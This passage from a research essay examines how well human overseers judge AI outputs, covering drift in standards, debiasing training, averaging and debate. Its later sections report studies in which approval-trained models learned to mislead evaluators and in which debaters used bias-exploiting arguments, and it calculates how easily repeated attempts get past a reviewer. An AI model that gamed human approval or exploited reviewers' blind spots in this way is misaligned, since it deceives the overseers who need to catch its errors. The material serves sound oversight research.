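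The cases just before an anchor also affect the verdict on it. *AMEL* (2026) describes a test of AI judges that could also work for people. The judge sees the same item with no earlier cases, after a history of mostly "yes" verdicts, after mostly "no" verdicts, and after an even mix. For the AI judges, the effect of the history didn't keep growing as the history got longer. With people, the comparison would help a tester distinguish a lasting change of standard from a brief reaction to the last few cases.

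### Comparing the first state with the last

Anchor items could miss the problem with the spending limit, because the overseer might follow the same rule on the first request and the tenth, approving any increase of a quarter. The tester has to ask her about the total increase across all the requests.

Suppose a tester asks 100 overseers whether to raise the limit straight from $100 to $931, and 12 agree. Another 100 overseers receive the ten small requests instead, and 70 approve all ten. An approval rate of about 96.5% among the remaining overseers at each step would produce this result (0.965¹⁰ ≈ 0.70), so no single step would look alarming. The tester then shows those 70 the original limit beside the current one and asks which they would choose today. Forty go back to $100 and 30 keep $931.

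| When the tester asks | Overseers out of 100 who accept $931 |
|---|---|
| At the start, in one step | 12 |
| After ten small increases | 70 |
| After comparing $100 with $931 | 30 |

The 40 who went back had allowed a change they didn't support once they saw all of it. The small steps may have persuaded another 18, the difference between 30 and 12. This conclusion holds only if the overseers learned nothing new about the agent along the way. If they had watched it spend $300 wisely for a month, they would have had good reason to trust it with more.

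To score an overseer, the tester would need to give her many such chains on different subjects and count how often she approves every step but rejects the result. This score would miss an overseer whose standards had shifted so far that she accepted the result too. The tester could catch some of these cases by asking the overseer about the full change weeks before the chain begins, among many unrelated questions, though her first answer might influence her later ones.

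Some indirect evidence suggests that comparing cases side by side helps. Harvard Magazine's *Making organizations moral* (2014) describes a study in which supervisors tended to favour men for quantitative tasks and women for verbal ones when they judged job candidates one at a time, but relied on the candidates' performance when they compared men and women side by side. The study concerned stereotypes, so it doesn't show that comparison would undo a gradual change in a judge's standards.

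### When a standard ought to move

People can also reach a better view by small steps. In 1832, the British Parliament gave the vote to more men but still excluded most men and all women. It extended the vote further in stages, and women gained it on the same terms as men in 1928. Most of the politicians who voted for the first reform would have rejected the last. Comparing the standards of 1832 and 1928 would show a large change, but not that the change was a mistake.

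Levari and colleagues take no position on whether it is good that concepts such as abuse and prejudice have widened, but they argue that the answer depends on what the concept is for. A shopper should be more willing to call a speckled banana ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. Similarly, an overseer judging which of two replies is more helpful should compare them with each other, while one judging whether a reply gives a dangerous dose of a drug needs a fixed standard.

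Hall and colleagues offer a similar defence of the people who argued for reversed answers. They suggest that the results may show openness to change, and that perhaps only a rigid mind could always stick to its principles. This is generous, because these people had heard no new argument from anyone else. But it raises a fair concern about the tests, since an overseer who never changes her mind would score perfectly on both the anchors and the chain.

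The tester could therefore include chains in which every step comes with a good reason, such as accounts showing that the agent spent the last increase well. A good judge should move further on these than on chains without reasons. The tester could also run a chain backwards, starting some overseers at $931 and offering them ten small cuts. Good reasons support one direction more than the other, as the case for giving women the vote did, so overseers who accept the cuts as readily as others accepted the increases are probably agreeing to small steps whatever the direction.

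### Do some people reliably resist drift?

A developer could use these tests to choose overseers only if the same people keep doing well. The experiments on dots, survey answers and biased AI show how far people's judgments shifted in a particular task, but they don't show whether the people who shifted least would also shift least in a later session or when exposed to a different kind of drift.

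People may differ in how easily their standards shift. More experienced decision-makers were less biased against repeating a verdict. In Hall and colleagues' experiment, politically active people noticed more of the reversals when the statements concerned current controversies than when they concerned general principles. Both results could reflect familiarity with the material, in which case an overseer who resists drift on medical questions might not resist it on financial ones. Bias was also weaker where incentives were stronger, so some of the difference may reflect the job rather than the person.

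If almost everyone's standard moves by about the same amount, these tests will rank individuals poorly, as tests of framing can. To find out whether resistance is a lasting trait, a developer would have to give the same overseers several of these tests, repeat them months later with new material, and see whether the same people resisted most each time.

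## Can training or better procedures improve a judge?

If most overseers like flattery, or let a spending limit gradually rise, a developer gains little by choosing different people from the same pool. The developer could instead train the overseers, hoping to improve their judgment on any task, or change the procedure so that the same people make fewer mistakes on this one. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* draws a similar distinction between changing people's ability or motivation, which they carry into new situations, and changing how they make a particular judgment.

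### Considering the opposite

The easiest thing to try is an instruction. People tend to find new evidence on social issues more convincing when it supports their own side, a bias that Lord, Lepper and Preston studied in *Considering the opposite* (1984). Telling people to consider the opposite reduced this bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. For instance, they could ask themselves whether they would have rated a study as highly if it had reached the other conclusion. Considering the opposite also worked better in a second experiment, in which people tested their impressions of someone's personality.

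A later test was less encouraging. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023), which fixed its methods in advance, compared three techniques against no intervention. Neither considering the opposite nor learning about bias significantly reduced people's tendency to favour evidence for their own side, the bias Lord and colleagues had studied.

Results on other tasks are mixed too. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, a supplier's good record inflated people's ratings of it. Considering the opposite lowered the average cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75 but made no clear difference to the service rating. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* reports more success with a puzzle in which people must work out a hidden rule for number sequences, and usually fail because they only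 try sequences that fit their first guess.

The instruction may work for an unhelpful reason, which is that people who imagine an opposing view simply split the difference. Suppose an overseer first gives a reply 9 out of 10, then thinks of the case against it and lowers the score to 7. The new score is more accurate if the reply deserved a 6, but less accurate if it deserved a 10.

### An hour of training

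Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether a single training session has lasting effects. Their first experiment covered confirmation bias (seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes), the habit of blaming people's character for things their circumstances explain, and the belief that one is less biased than others. The researchers randomly assigned people to watch a 30-minute video about these biases or play a detective game for about an hour. Players received feedback on how biased their decisions were, along with practice questions.

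Of the 243 people who finished the session, 196 took another version of the tests eight weeks later. The table shows how much bias fell from its level before training, as an effect size (d). Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Training | Immediately | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Game, all three biases | 1.68 | 1.11 |
| Video, all three biases | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Game, confirmation bias only | 1.09 | 0.58 |
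| Video, confirmation bias only | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The game taught only three of the six forms of confirmation bias tested. Players' bias on the other three still fell by 0.79 immediately and 0.65 after eight weeks. There was no untrained group for comparison, so part of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests before. But practice can't explain why players improved more than viewers.

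Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the game affected a decision that nobody had linked to it. They analysed the decisions of 290 graduate business students in Paris who were asked in a course whether a motor-racing team should enter a race. The case was modelled on the space shuttle Challenger launch. Racing looked profitable, but two charts read together showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

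Of the students who had played the game, 58.8% still made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 72.2% of those who hadn't yet played it. Sellier and colleagues report a 29% reduction in their abstract, but these figures give a relative reduction of 19%, or about 13 percentage points. The game's effect was not clearly weaker among the 57 students who had played it at least six weeks earlier. University grades and scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test and a business-school entrance exam didn't predict the decision.

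Students picked their own training sessions, so better decision-makers might have signed up earlier. But when Sellier and colleagues compared only students who trained within three days before or after the case, the gap was larger (48.0% against 72.7%). That makes the sign-up explanation less likely, although random assignment would have been better.

Forecasting is a harder test, because nobody knows the outcomes when people make their predictions. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to less than an hour of training in probability. The training taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events happen and to average several estimates. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained forecasters had Brier scores 6–11% better than untrained ones across four years of new questions, a modest improvement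 in the accuracy of real judgments. Moore and colleagues found that training also roughly halved overconfidence over a year.

Across many kinds of training, the average effect is small. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. They combined results from 41 studies and estimated an improvement of 0.26 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen trained student would do better than a randomly chosen untrained one about 57% of the time. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods.

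*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the reviewers' own account, adds that games did better than lectures and that overconfidence responded well to feedback, but confirmation bias hardly changed. The result for confirmation bias is hard to reconcile with the detective game, or with *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). That study found less confirmation bias in both government risk analysts and students after a 40-minute session, though it tested people immediately and had no untrained group. Morewedge and Scopelliti worked on all three studies, so independent replications would be valuable.

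Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe games from other teams that reduced confirmation bias for eight weeks. They found 12 studies that retested people after at least two weeks, but only one checked whether training changed behaviour in a realistic setting unlike the training. They concluded that there was too little evidence that such training improves real-life decisions.

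### Better judgment or a better score?

Training can raise a person's score without improving the judgment the score is supposed to measure. In Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment, people who watched the video were better at recognising biases immediately afterwards than people who played the game, averaging 69 out of 100 compared with 59, but their own answers remained more biased. A developer who chose between the two by quizzing overseers about biases would have picked the less effective training.

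It is also easy to coach people for tests that rely on trick questions. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a short online training that raised scores on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. People answer three trick questions, read explanations of the answers, write down what they have learned and are told to rely on reflection in the next task. An overseer who has just done this will be looking for traps, but she may not look for them after reviewing hundreds of chatbot replies that week. Coaching overseers for a test also makes it harder to use that test to choose between them, since a high score may reflect only the coaching.

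Training can also make people more suspicious of everything. Suppose an overseer initially approves 80% of good replies and 40% of bad ones. After training, she approves 60% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. If the test contains only bad replies, her score rises from 60% to 80%. But her d′ is 1.09 both times, so she has become stricter without getting better at telling good replies from bad. The racing case has this weakness, because withdrawing was the right answer for everybody. Sellier and colleagues found that trained students' lower confidence didn't explain their choices, but a second case in which the team ought to race would have tested this more directly.

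*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students who took a semester-long critical thinking class with 284 who took other philosophy classes. The critical thinking class taught simple rules, such as ignoring money already lost, and students applied them to varied cases for the rest of the term. The tests included sound arguments, and students rated how strongly the facts supported each conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). In one item, the conclusion was that a law had reduced crime in Moldova, and the supporting fact was that crime fell by 3% in the two years after the law took effect.

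Trained students' average rating of that argument fell from 4.34 to 2.73, while the other students' rating hardly changed. On an argument that relied on money already lost, the trained students' rating fell from 5.37 to 1.41. Their rating of a sound argument about causes fell only from 4.21 to 3.97, so they had mostly learned to tell weak arguments from strong ones.

When tested with new questions 16 months later, the trained students still rated the argument about lost money 1.86, compared with 4.17 for the others. But only 28 trained students answered this time, and students had chosen their own classes. The tests also all used the same layout, a "statement of facts" followed by a conclusion. Former students may take that layout as a signal to look for a flaw, and an overseer's ordinary work contains no such signal.

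To find out whether training improves oversight, a developer could train a randomly chosen half of the overseers, wait several months, and then add unannounced test cases to everyone's normal work. Some would be flattering but false replies, and others would be equally warm but accurate. Training has worked if the trained half reject more of the false replies without rejecting more of the accurate ones.

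### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

Asking overseers to explain every approval, in the hope of making them more careful, may not improve their judgment. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested something similar in *Thinking Too Much* (1991). They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (an average correlation of 0.55), but those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less (0.11). In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose the courses that earlier students had rated highly.

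Wilson and Schooler thought that people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then change their preferences to match. An overseer might sense that a reply is manipulative but find it easier to write that it is clear and polite. After writing that, she might approve the reply.

A jam experiment with about 25 people in each group is weak evidence, and experts' taste is a debatable standard. In 1999, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine found a similar effect using a better standard, the actual results of basketball games. Fans who analysed their reasons predicted those results less accurately, which supports the general idea, although the study didn't repeat the jam experiment. A replication with 399 participants, published in 2015, found no support for the stronger claim that people make better complex choices after being distracted than after thinking. The jam result is therefore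 a reason to test written explanations before requiring them, but not to stop overseers from thinking.

### Does reflection improve moral views?

Arguments can change people's moral opinions. In *Ethics Classes Can Influence Student Behavior* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had some philosophy students study the ethics of eating meat and others the ethics of giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the meat ethics group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The students who had studied meat also bought less of it on campus.

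Some of these students had also watched a video, so the argument may not have been what persuaded them. In a follow-up published in 2021, all 730 students read an argument for vegetarianism and discussed it, but only half saw footage of factory farms. Agreement rose from 37% to 54%, and the footage made no difference. So reading and discussing the argument seems to have been enough to shift opinion, at least for a few days. The experiments couldn't settle whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, so they couldn't show whether the students' views had improved.

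In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) examine the much larger claim that societies have made moral progress because many people reasoned their way to better beliefs. Their main target is a theory by the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, in which people notice that they treat similar cases differently and revise the less defensible verdict. For example, a man who objects to cruelty to dogs might come to object to cruelty to pigs.

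Kumar and Campbell's experimental evidence is that people's judgments about trolley problems depend on the order in which they see the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman treated this as a bias, but Kumar and Campbell explain it as an effort to be consistent. Rehren and Blunden point out that there are other explanations, and that one of the effects is only about half a point on a seven-point scale. That is a much smaller change than giving up the belief that slavery is just, which requires a complete reversal.

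Small changes could add up if people reasoned often and each change lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no studies that follow people long enough to show this. They also cite a systematic review in which most experiments that encouraged or obstructed reflection had no significant effect on moral judgments. Similarly, the 15-second pause did not protect philosophers from framing. But almost 80% of the studies in the review used dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, so the review may be weak evidence about reasoning on other moral questions.

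History doesn't settle this either. Suppose that over fifty years 30% of a country's people learn more about a minority, and 30% drop their prejudice against it. These could be largely different people, in which case learning the facts didn't cause most of the change. Even if they are the same people, losing the prejudice may have made them curious, or a third cause such as social pressure may explain both. Where contact between groups reduces prejudice, research suggests that lower anxiety and greater empathy matter more than knowledge.

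Rehren and Blunden conclude that nobody knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. More thought could entrench a mistake. SIPS's *Motivated Reasoning* (2025), a conference announcement, describes a planned replication of a 2023 study that suggested elaborate reasoning makes people more likely to fit information to their beliefs. A developer can sensibly give overseers time and good arguments, but shouldn't assume that a verdict is better because it changed after reflection.

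### Averaging, and the error it leaves

Procedures can reduce some errors without making any individual judge better. Suppose replies deserve scores out of 100 and each overseer's scores contain random error with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose too that every overseer scores flattering replies 5 points too high. The typical error of the average of n independent overseers is

typical error = √(shared bias² + random error²/n).

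For one overseer, this is √(25 + 100), or about 11.2. For 25 overseers, it is √(25 + 4), or about 5.4. Nearly all of that is the shared bias, which keeps it from falling below 5 however many overseers are added.

Overseers who see one another's scores before giving their own will also share some of their random errors. The last column of the table gives the results if these errors correlate at 0.3.

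| Overseers | Typical error if they judge independently | Typical error if their random errors correlate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 25 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 7.5 |

Five independent overseers are more accurate here than a hundred who have influenced one another. Keeping first scores private takes almost no effort, so it probably offers the most benefit for the effort of any of these procedures.

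Training that reduces a shared bias is most valuable to a developer who already averages many judgments, provided that the trainees don't all learn the same new mistake. By the same formula, if training halves the shared bias to 2.5, a single overseer's typical error falls only from 11.2 to 10.3, because most of it was random. The typical error of an average of 25 overseers falls from 5.4 to 3.2, whereas adding another 25 untrained people would reduce it only to 5.2.

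### Scoring sheets

With a scoring sheet, an overseer could score a reply separately for accuracy, honesty and kindness, and the developer could combine the scores with fixed weights. Scoring each quality separately makes her less likely to let a kind tone raise the accuracy score without noticing. The fixed weights prevent her from changing how much each quality counts over the course of a day.

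Evidence from other fields suggests that better procedures can improve judgement. Morewedge and colleagues cite research finding that very simple mathematical models were more accurate than trained professionals at parole decisions and personnel evaluations. Structured job interviews ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers by set rules. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates that they correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

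Employers can eventually see which hires perform well and adjust their scoring sheets, but a developer has no similar way to check how much weight honesty should get when a chatbot comforts a grieving man. If the sheet gives kindness too much weight, every overseer who follows it will make the same mistake, and averaging their scores won't remove it. The sheet should therefore let overseers record that a total seems wrong, and the developer should review those cases rather than treat them as disobedience.

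### When overseers should talk

Discussion helps most when one person knows something the others don't. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires factual questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual first answers. So discussion can remove a shared error that averaging would leave.

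Discussion can instead strengthen what a group already believes on political and moral questions. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had small groups from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the Boulder residents were more liberal and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative, even in their private answers, and opinions within each group were more alike. A developer who saw only the final answers might take this agreement as evidence that the group was right.

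A developer can get some of the benefit of discussion without losing the overseers' first opinions. Each overseer scores a reply privately, the group exchanges reasons, and everyone scores it privately again. The developer keeps both sets of scores. If one overseer noticed a false claim that the others missed, the second scores should be better, and the developer can check whether they usually are by including a few items with known answers. If the scores on those items converge without becoming more accurate, the developer should go back to averaging the first set.

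## Does good judgment hold up when an AI is trained to win approval?

Even if an overseer does well on known-answer items and keeps her standards steady for months, training makes the AI system she judges produce more of whatever she accepts, including the bad replies she accepts by mistake. A test on ordinary replies measures how often she makes such mistakes, but training then changes which replies she sees.

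### A hundred attempts to get past one reviewer

Suppose an overseer wrongly approves 5% of bad outputs. If she reviews 100 bad outputs, the chance that she rejects them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the chance that she approves at least one is about 99.4%.

| Share of bad outputs she approves | Chance of approving at least one in 100 | Chance of approving at least one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
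| 5% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 39.4% |

Mistakenly approving one output matters far more if it is a request to do something irreversible than if it is a clumsy chatbot reply. During training, even one approval also gives the developer's algorithm an output to reinforce.

To keep the chance of a mistake in 100 attempts below 5%, the developer would need an overseer who approves only about one bad output in 2,000. No ordinary test can identify such a person. Someone who approves 3% of bad outputs has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on a test of 100, and would then have a 95% chance of approving at least one of the next 100. To be 95% confident that an overseer's approval rate for bad outputs is below 0.05%, the tester would have to watch her reject about 6,000 of them without a mistake, which would take 100 hours at a minute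 each.

These figures assume that her verdicts are independent, meaning that rejecting one bad output doesn't change her chance of rejecting the next. But real mistakes often come from habits. If she approves any medical claim that comes with a reference, and the 100 outputs are rewordings of one claim, she will probably approve nearly all of them or none. The chance that she approves at least one bad output is then closer to 5% than to 99.4%, but if she approves one, she will probably approve most of the others.

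### The errors that remain after training

Training builds on whatever has already worked, so it isn't a series of random attempts either. Suppose an overseer approves every correct answer and the 5% of wrong answers that sound authoritative. Suppose also that training multiplies the odds of an approved answer by e⁵, or about 148. The formula used earlier for flattering replies gives this figure if approved answers score one point higher and β is 5. The table shows the effect on an easier task, which the AI system initially gets right half the time, and on a harder one, which it initially gets right 1% of the time.

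| Answers | Easier task, before | Easier task, after | Harder task, before | Harder task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 94.7% | 1% | 15.2% |
| Wrong but approved | 2.5% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 75.2% |
| Wrong and rejected | 47.5% | 0.6% | 94.0% | 9.6% |

On the easier task, training works as the developer intends. On the harder one, the overseer's approval rate rises from 6% to 90%, but five out of six answers she approves are wrong. On both tasks, she approves 89% of the wrong answers she sees after training, although her judgment hasn't changed.

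Choosing a better overseer still helps. If she approved only 1% of wrong answers at first, the same training on the harder task would make 38% of answers correct, compared with 15%. But she would now approve 60% of the wrong answers she saw, even though she would have caught 99% of them in the test. The example is also favorable to both overseers, because it assumes that training only changes how common existing kinds of answer are. Real training could produce convincing errors of a kind that no test included.

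Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models much weaker than today's. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 computing and engineering students to judge short programs, with ten minutes for each. The researchers gave the evaluators warm-up examples and checked their skill. The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after approval training without knowing which were which.

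Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. To see whether the evaluators had become easier to mislead, Wen and colleagues looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41% of these wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. For programs, the share rose by 18 points. Evaluators also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

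The system was trained without the evaluators' own ratings. For the passages, the rewards came from models trained on other people's judgments. For the programs, it was rewarded for passing two simple tests, chosen to resemble the checks that evaluators usually ran. The system had therefore learned to exploit weaknesses that people share, and replacing one evaluator with another from the same pool would probably not have helped much.

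### More research, more confidence in a wrong answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether more time and a search engine would help people judge an AI's answers. In the study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then did about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right 75% of the time.

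People became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among those who could earn a $15 bonus for most of the questions they got right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the AI's answer, even if that claim wasn't the one that mattered. Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, written by the same AI, but the list didn't make them more accurate. Domain experts thought only about 40% of these questions were likely to help.

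Participants ended up right about 74% of the time, no better than the AI. A separate group of ten people who did their research without seeing an AI's answer were right 73% of the time. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 58% and 50%.

There is little sign that some of the people who saw the AI's answers were better overseers than others. The scores in their two groups had standard deviations of 4 and 6 points, and luck alone would produce about 6 points if everyone had the same 74% chance of answering each of 48 questions correctly. The ten people without AI had a standard deviation of 12 points. That group is very small, but the difference makes sense if most people went along with the AI, since skilled and poor researchers would then get similar scores. A developer who tested people's research skills without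 AI might find large differences that disappear when the same people check an AI's work.

In Anthropic's 2022 sandwiching trial, people working with an unreliable assistant beat the assistant alone, but that result now looks less encouraging too. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they had continued past the first exchange with the assistant. They think many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the AI. This strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't, and it requires no skill in spotting the AI's mistakes.

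### People as judges of debates

Debate is meant to solve this problem by adding an opponent who has an incentive to point out the mistakes. Early results were mixed. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, debate helped judges in a 2023 experiment when skilled people argued the two sides, but not when GPT-4 did. Experiments in 2024, in which AI debaters argued questions about code before judges who couldn't program, had mostly negative results.

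Another 2024 experiment, led by Akbir Khan, had more positive results. AI debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and people judged more accurately after reading their debates. Making the debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy further. But when a single AI adviser argued for one assigned answer, making it more persuasive made judges less accurate. Persuasive skill seems to do less harm when an equally skilled opponent argues back.

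Later experiments support this. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately and with better calibration after a debate than after hearing from one adviser, even if they had strong opinions beforehand. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

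Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. So debate helped, but judges still chose the false statement 42% of the time, with only two possible answers. Combining several judges' votes, and giving more weight to the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges talk to one another after the debate did not improve accuracy.

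The debaters in that experiment had not been trained to win over these judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to testing the effects of such training in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. In their debates about detective stories, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. For most of the debates, an AI rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known human bias while relying on nearly the same evidence. They kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges. Each of 369 people then judged one debate.

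The slanted arguments moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). When the first speaker used slanted arguments, 67% of people chose the first speaker's suspect, compared with 50% when the second speaker used them. But 71% did when neither speaker used them, so it isn't clear that the first speaker gained anything from the slant. Only 72 people judged those unaltered debates, so the 71% figure has a wide margin of error.

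The order of speakers made a bigger difference than the slant. People were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A developer can correct for the order effect by showing each debate in both orders to different judges, but slanted arguments may be hard to detect.

Judges were poor at detecting slanted debates. In those debates, 55% reported bias, but so did 49% in the unaltered ones, a d′ of about 0.17, which is close to guessing. Judges who correctly identified the slanted side chose it less often than other judges did (48% compared with 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit (52% compared with 51%). This makes sense because the slanted side accused the real culprit in half of the debates, so distrusting it was wrong as often as right. Teaching overseers to be suspicious of polished arguments could fail in the same way.

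### When confidence stops being a guide

A developer might get more accurate judgments by relying on overseers' most confident verdicts. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. About 28% of verdicts met that threshold.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite. Accuracy hardly varied with confidence, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time. In the slanted debates, each extra point of confidence on a seven-point scale was associated with 19% higher odds of having chosen the slanted side, though this result was only just statistically significant.

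The two studies used different subjects and different kinds of debate, so the slant may not explain the contrast. That explanation would fit Wen and colleagues' finding that people became confident in wrong answers after the AI was trained to win approval. Confidence may be informative while nobody is trying to influence it, but stop being informative once an AI system learns what makes people feel sure. A calibration score from ordinary questions would then be out of date by the time the developer relied on it. A tester could check this by measuring the same overseers' calibration on outputs from before and after training.

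### Which judges did better?

Several of these studies recorded something about the judges that a developer could have known in advance.

| Study | Measured in the judges | Link with judging well |
|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Numeracy | Weak (r = 0.25) |
| | Reasoning with syllogisms | Weak (r = 0.15) |
| | A version of the Cognitive Reflection Test | None detected |
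| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | Experience of medicine, law or invented languages | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Experience of judging or taking part in debates | None detected |
| | Familiarity with the type of bias used | None detected |
| | Familiarity with detective stories | Slightly worse |
| Carro and colleagues | Low confidence before the debate | Improved 4–5 points more, possibly by chance |

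In the first experiment in the table, 192 people each questioned an AI model about four problems. Even the weak links with numeracy and syllogisms disappeared when the researchers included those scores in their main statistical models. Among Liu and colleagues' judges, people who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't. This is one borderline result among many comparisons, so it is probably best ignored.

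This is discouraging for anyone hoping to pick overseers with a short test, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the studies were comparing procedures and collected very little data on each judge. Suppose that judges' true accuracy averages 60% and varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is enough to matter. If each judge sees only one debate, luck will account for about 96% of the variation in results. A test that correlated at 0.5 with true accuracy would correlate at only 0.10 with whether the verdicts were correct, and a study of 369 people would fail to detect that correlation about half the time. If each judge saw 40 debates, the correlation would be about 0.40 and easy to detect.

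Recchia and colleagues' second experiment is the most informative because it had 48 questions for each person, while Liu and colleagues and Carro and colleagues gave each person a single debate. People hardly differed in the Recchia experiment. None of the measures in the table covers open-minded thinking or a person's record of telling true claims from false ones on similar material. That record would be more natural to try, since discrimination was among the better predictors of forecasters' accuracy.

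The kind of evidence judges relied on seemed to matter in one of the detective stories, about a stolen necklace. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the rest. But in another story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. A rule about what evidence to look for helps only if that evidence supports the right answer, and a debater that learned the rule could exploit it.

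### Strong judges and weak judges

Debate might help some judges and harm others. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell compare it to an amplifier. A judge may have a bias but be willing to drop it when a debater points it out, and debate then makes her fairer. Another judge may enjoy having her bias confirmed. Debaters trained to win her vote will learn to confirm it, and her verdicts will get worse. Irving and Askell therefore expect debate to help only judges above some threshold of ability.

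Majority voting works in a similar way, turning a modest difference in individual accuracy into a large difference in the group's accuracy. If 25 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 15%.

Irving and Askell also explain how the threshold idea could fail. Debate might neither help nor hurt much across a wide middle range. The threshold might also vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. In that case, a developer couldn't set one pass mark for all overseers.

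Carro and colleagues found something like amplification in AI judges. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about a topic before it read a debate. The debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. But debate corrected some false beliefs in other models, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%. Among people, debate corrected far more mistaken answers than it introduced.

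None of this tests the threshold directly, because having a false starting belief is different from being poor at judging arguments. A direct test would measure many people's ability to judge arguments, have them all judge debates between AI systems trained to win, and check whether debate helped the best judges and harmed the worst. The training matters because an untrained debater may never find the weakness that puts a judge below the threshold.

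### Errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing good judges will not be enough. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next AI system is safe, while people review the results. Much of that research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one.

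Their argument about reviewers goes roughly as follows.

1. Developers train the agents to produce research that people approve.
2. Training removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
3. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them.
4. In most fields, later experiments would eventually expose such errors. Here, the first sign of one might be the release of a dangerous system.

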